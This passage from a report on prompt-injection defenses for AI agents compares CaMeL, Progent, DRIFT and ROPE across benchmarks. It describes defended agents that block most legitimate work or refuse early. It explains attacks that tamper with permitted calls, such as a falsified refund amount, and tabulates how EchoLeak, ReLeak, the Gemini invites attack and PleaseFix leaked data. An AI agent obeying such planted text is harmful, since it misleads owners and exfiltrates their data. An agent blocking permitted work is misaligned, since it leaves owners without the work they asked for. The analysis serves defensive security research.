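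*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests. Its attacking model revises its text for up to 12 rounds and can be given a description of the defense. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of consumer apps, attacks on an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent succeeded 50.0 percent of the time. The DRIFT defense reduced this to 22.9 percent, and the CaMeL defense reduced it to zero. Both defenses also lowered the agent's task score when there was no attack, from 82.5 percent to 70.5 percent with DRIFT and 33.7 percent with CaMeL.

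Both security figures call for some caution. CaMeL's zero is partly due to limits on how the test could deliver planted text to it. DRIFT's 22.9 percent may overstate the harm, because the researchers counted an attack as successful once the agent requested the harmful call, even if the call never ran.

### When little gets done at all

Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's replanning tasks and allowed no attacks on them with any of the four models they report in detail. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security, because an agent that can't complete any work gives an attacker little to hijack.

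Progent did somewhat better, but it still blocked most legitimate work.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

AgentDyn gives an agent an average of 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues report that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from the larger set, and that its errors built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. The researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how much of the lost work an owner could have recovered by approving requests. Some of the researchers had helped build DRIFT, a competing defense.

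On some tasks, Progent kept the agent from doing most of its work and still let attacks through. Ma, Li and colleagues also ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, which involve email, calendars, files and banking. With Progent, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 5 percent of its owner's tasks when there was no attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded 28.5 percent of the time and static ones 31 percent. Without a defense, the agent completed 40 percent of the tasks, but 90.5 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded.

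ROPE had the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks across AgentDyn. With ROPE, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 43.3 percent of tasks, compared with 46.7 percent without it, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9 percent of the time. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 25.0 percent with ROPE, down from 36.7 percent without it. These are the most promising figures for an agent that has to replan, but ROPE's developers helped produce them.

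### Harm through permitted actions

Wang, Li and colleagues (*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defenses and judged that 34 of the defenses could not handle tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. They then tested several defenses on such tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent use an unauthorized tool. It helped little when planted text changed a detail in a permitted call or supplied a false fact on which the agent based a decision.

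Progent also completed fewer than 30 percent of the tasks in that test. It took 79 percent as long as the undefended agent, but only because it often refused early. The attacks were written for the tasks, not for Progent, so attackers did not need to know its rules to make it fail.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) presents 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the owner's own task. In one, the owner asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false reason to pay $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that permits refunds won't block the wrong one unless it also checks the amount.

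| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT, filter only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, filter and plan checks | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

These figures are averages over five models. Progent hardly reduced attack success, because most attacks altered a value inside a call the task needed. Zhang and colleagues examined runs with two of the models, in which agents protected by Progent attempted 116 harmful calls. Progent blocked eight, all by checking the details of the call rather than through its list of permitted tools.

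DRIFT's plan checks did not lower attack success in this test either. Its protection came mainly from the language model that filters incoming text. On its own, the filter fully removed 78 to 85 percent of the attacks that gave the agent a new objective, but only 26 to 34 percent of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a value. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks by requiring details such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. The researchers wrote the policies and trust labels themselves, and CaMeL still completed only about one task in seven.

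Nobody had tuned these attacks to either Progent or CaMeL, so the coverage of Progent's rules seems to matter more than whether the attacker knows them. Injected text may be unable to change a fixed rule, but the rule can still miss a wrong number in a refund it permits.

### Wrong labels and wrong policies

CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE check where a value came from, so they depend on software recording its origin correctly. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. If the owner pastes a stranger's message into a request, the message becomes trusted before any check runs. A missing label can cause the same error. The deployed form of FIDES, for example, treats unlabeled data as trusted.

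The software also has to decide how much text one label should cover. An inbox search can return messages from several senders, and a web page can contain the site owner's article, readers' comments and an advertisement. If the whole result had a single label, the agent would either trust too much of it or treat useful information as hostile. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore divide results into passages and identify who controls each one. This is easier in a benchmark than on the web, where a page may not show who wrote which part.

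Even a correct label on a piece of content doesn't specify what the content's source is allowed to decide. In *MetaPI*, Zhang and colleagues propose treating content as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a company may change the amount on its own bill, but a job applicant may not state in a résumé that the personnel department has approved the hire. A false claim within the source's authority is misinformation, and detecting it usually requires independent evidence.

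In the Amazon cases, the owner specified which record should decide the matter. Real owners will often leave this out because they expect an assistant to know that a buyer can't set the refund policy. Someone then has to write that rule into a policy for the software to enforce. Ma, Li and colleagues say CaMeL and ROPE are immune to reworded attacks when their policies are correct, but software will also enforce a mistaken policy. They did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because each set of tools would have needed its own extensive policies.

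Some requests require untrusted text to trigger an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. Asking the owner to approve each of these actions brings back the risk of careless approval. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem, because no one yet has a principled account of which of these tasks a defense can make safe.

Side channels would remain even with correct labels and policies. Tracking every indirect influence would close more of them, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that this conflicts with keeping the software that enforces the policies small enough to verify.

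### Harm through words alone

A check on tool calls does not stop an agent from writing a false summary, which was the aim of the phishing email that Barracuda described in October 2026. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this kind of harm. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text that agents write.

An attack can also put false text in a message the owner wanted to send to someone else. In 38 of the 90 cases that Zhang and colleagues built, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email or a note closing a dispute. A policy can check a recipient against a list, but it has no similar way to check whether a paragraph is true. For important messages, someone still has to compare what the agent wrote with the original source.

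### Four documented attacks

The table compares four published attacks with the stated rules of four types of structural defense: capability separation, taint tracking of actions and outgoing data, permissions set for each request, and traffic restricted to listed sites.

All the entries are inferences from these rules and the discoverers' accounts of the attacks, not test results. They assume that the software labels content correctly and enforces the rule.

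| Case | Capability separation (inferred) | Taint tracking (inferred) | Per-request permissions (inferred) | Traffic limits (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: Copilot's answer leaked data through an image | Partly; the rule covers tool calls, but the data left in the displayed answer | Yes, if displaying an image counts as sending data | No; the leak needed no extra tool call | No; the request went to a listed Microsoft service |
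| ReLeak: Copilot leaked data through an image, a saved document and code | Partly; it covers saving files and running code, but not the image | Yes, if all three count as ways to send data | Partly; it covers files and code the request did not need, but not the image | Partly; it covers traffic from the code, but not requests relayed by a trusted service |
| Gemini invites: an event title triggered actions in the home and on the phone | Yes for actions, if the title also stays out of later planning; no for misleading answers | Yes for actions, if the label lasts into later messages; no for misleading answers | Yes for actions the owner's request did not need; no for misleading answers | Only for data sent to outside sites; home devices are not covered |
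| PleaseFix: an invite led Comet to read local files and send them out | Yes, if the plan for accepting a meeting comes only from the owner's request | Yes; outside text could not trigger opening or sending the files | Yes; accepting a meeting does not require local files | Yes, if the list leaves out the attacker's site |

Whether a defense would stop the two Copilot attacks depends largely on which features its designers treat as actions. Taint tracking covers the most failures in theory, but only if the designers have recognized that an image or a saved document can send data out.
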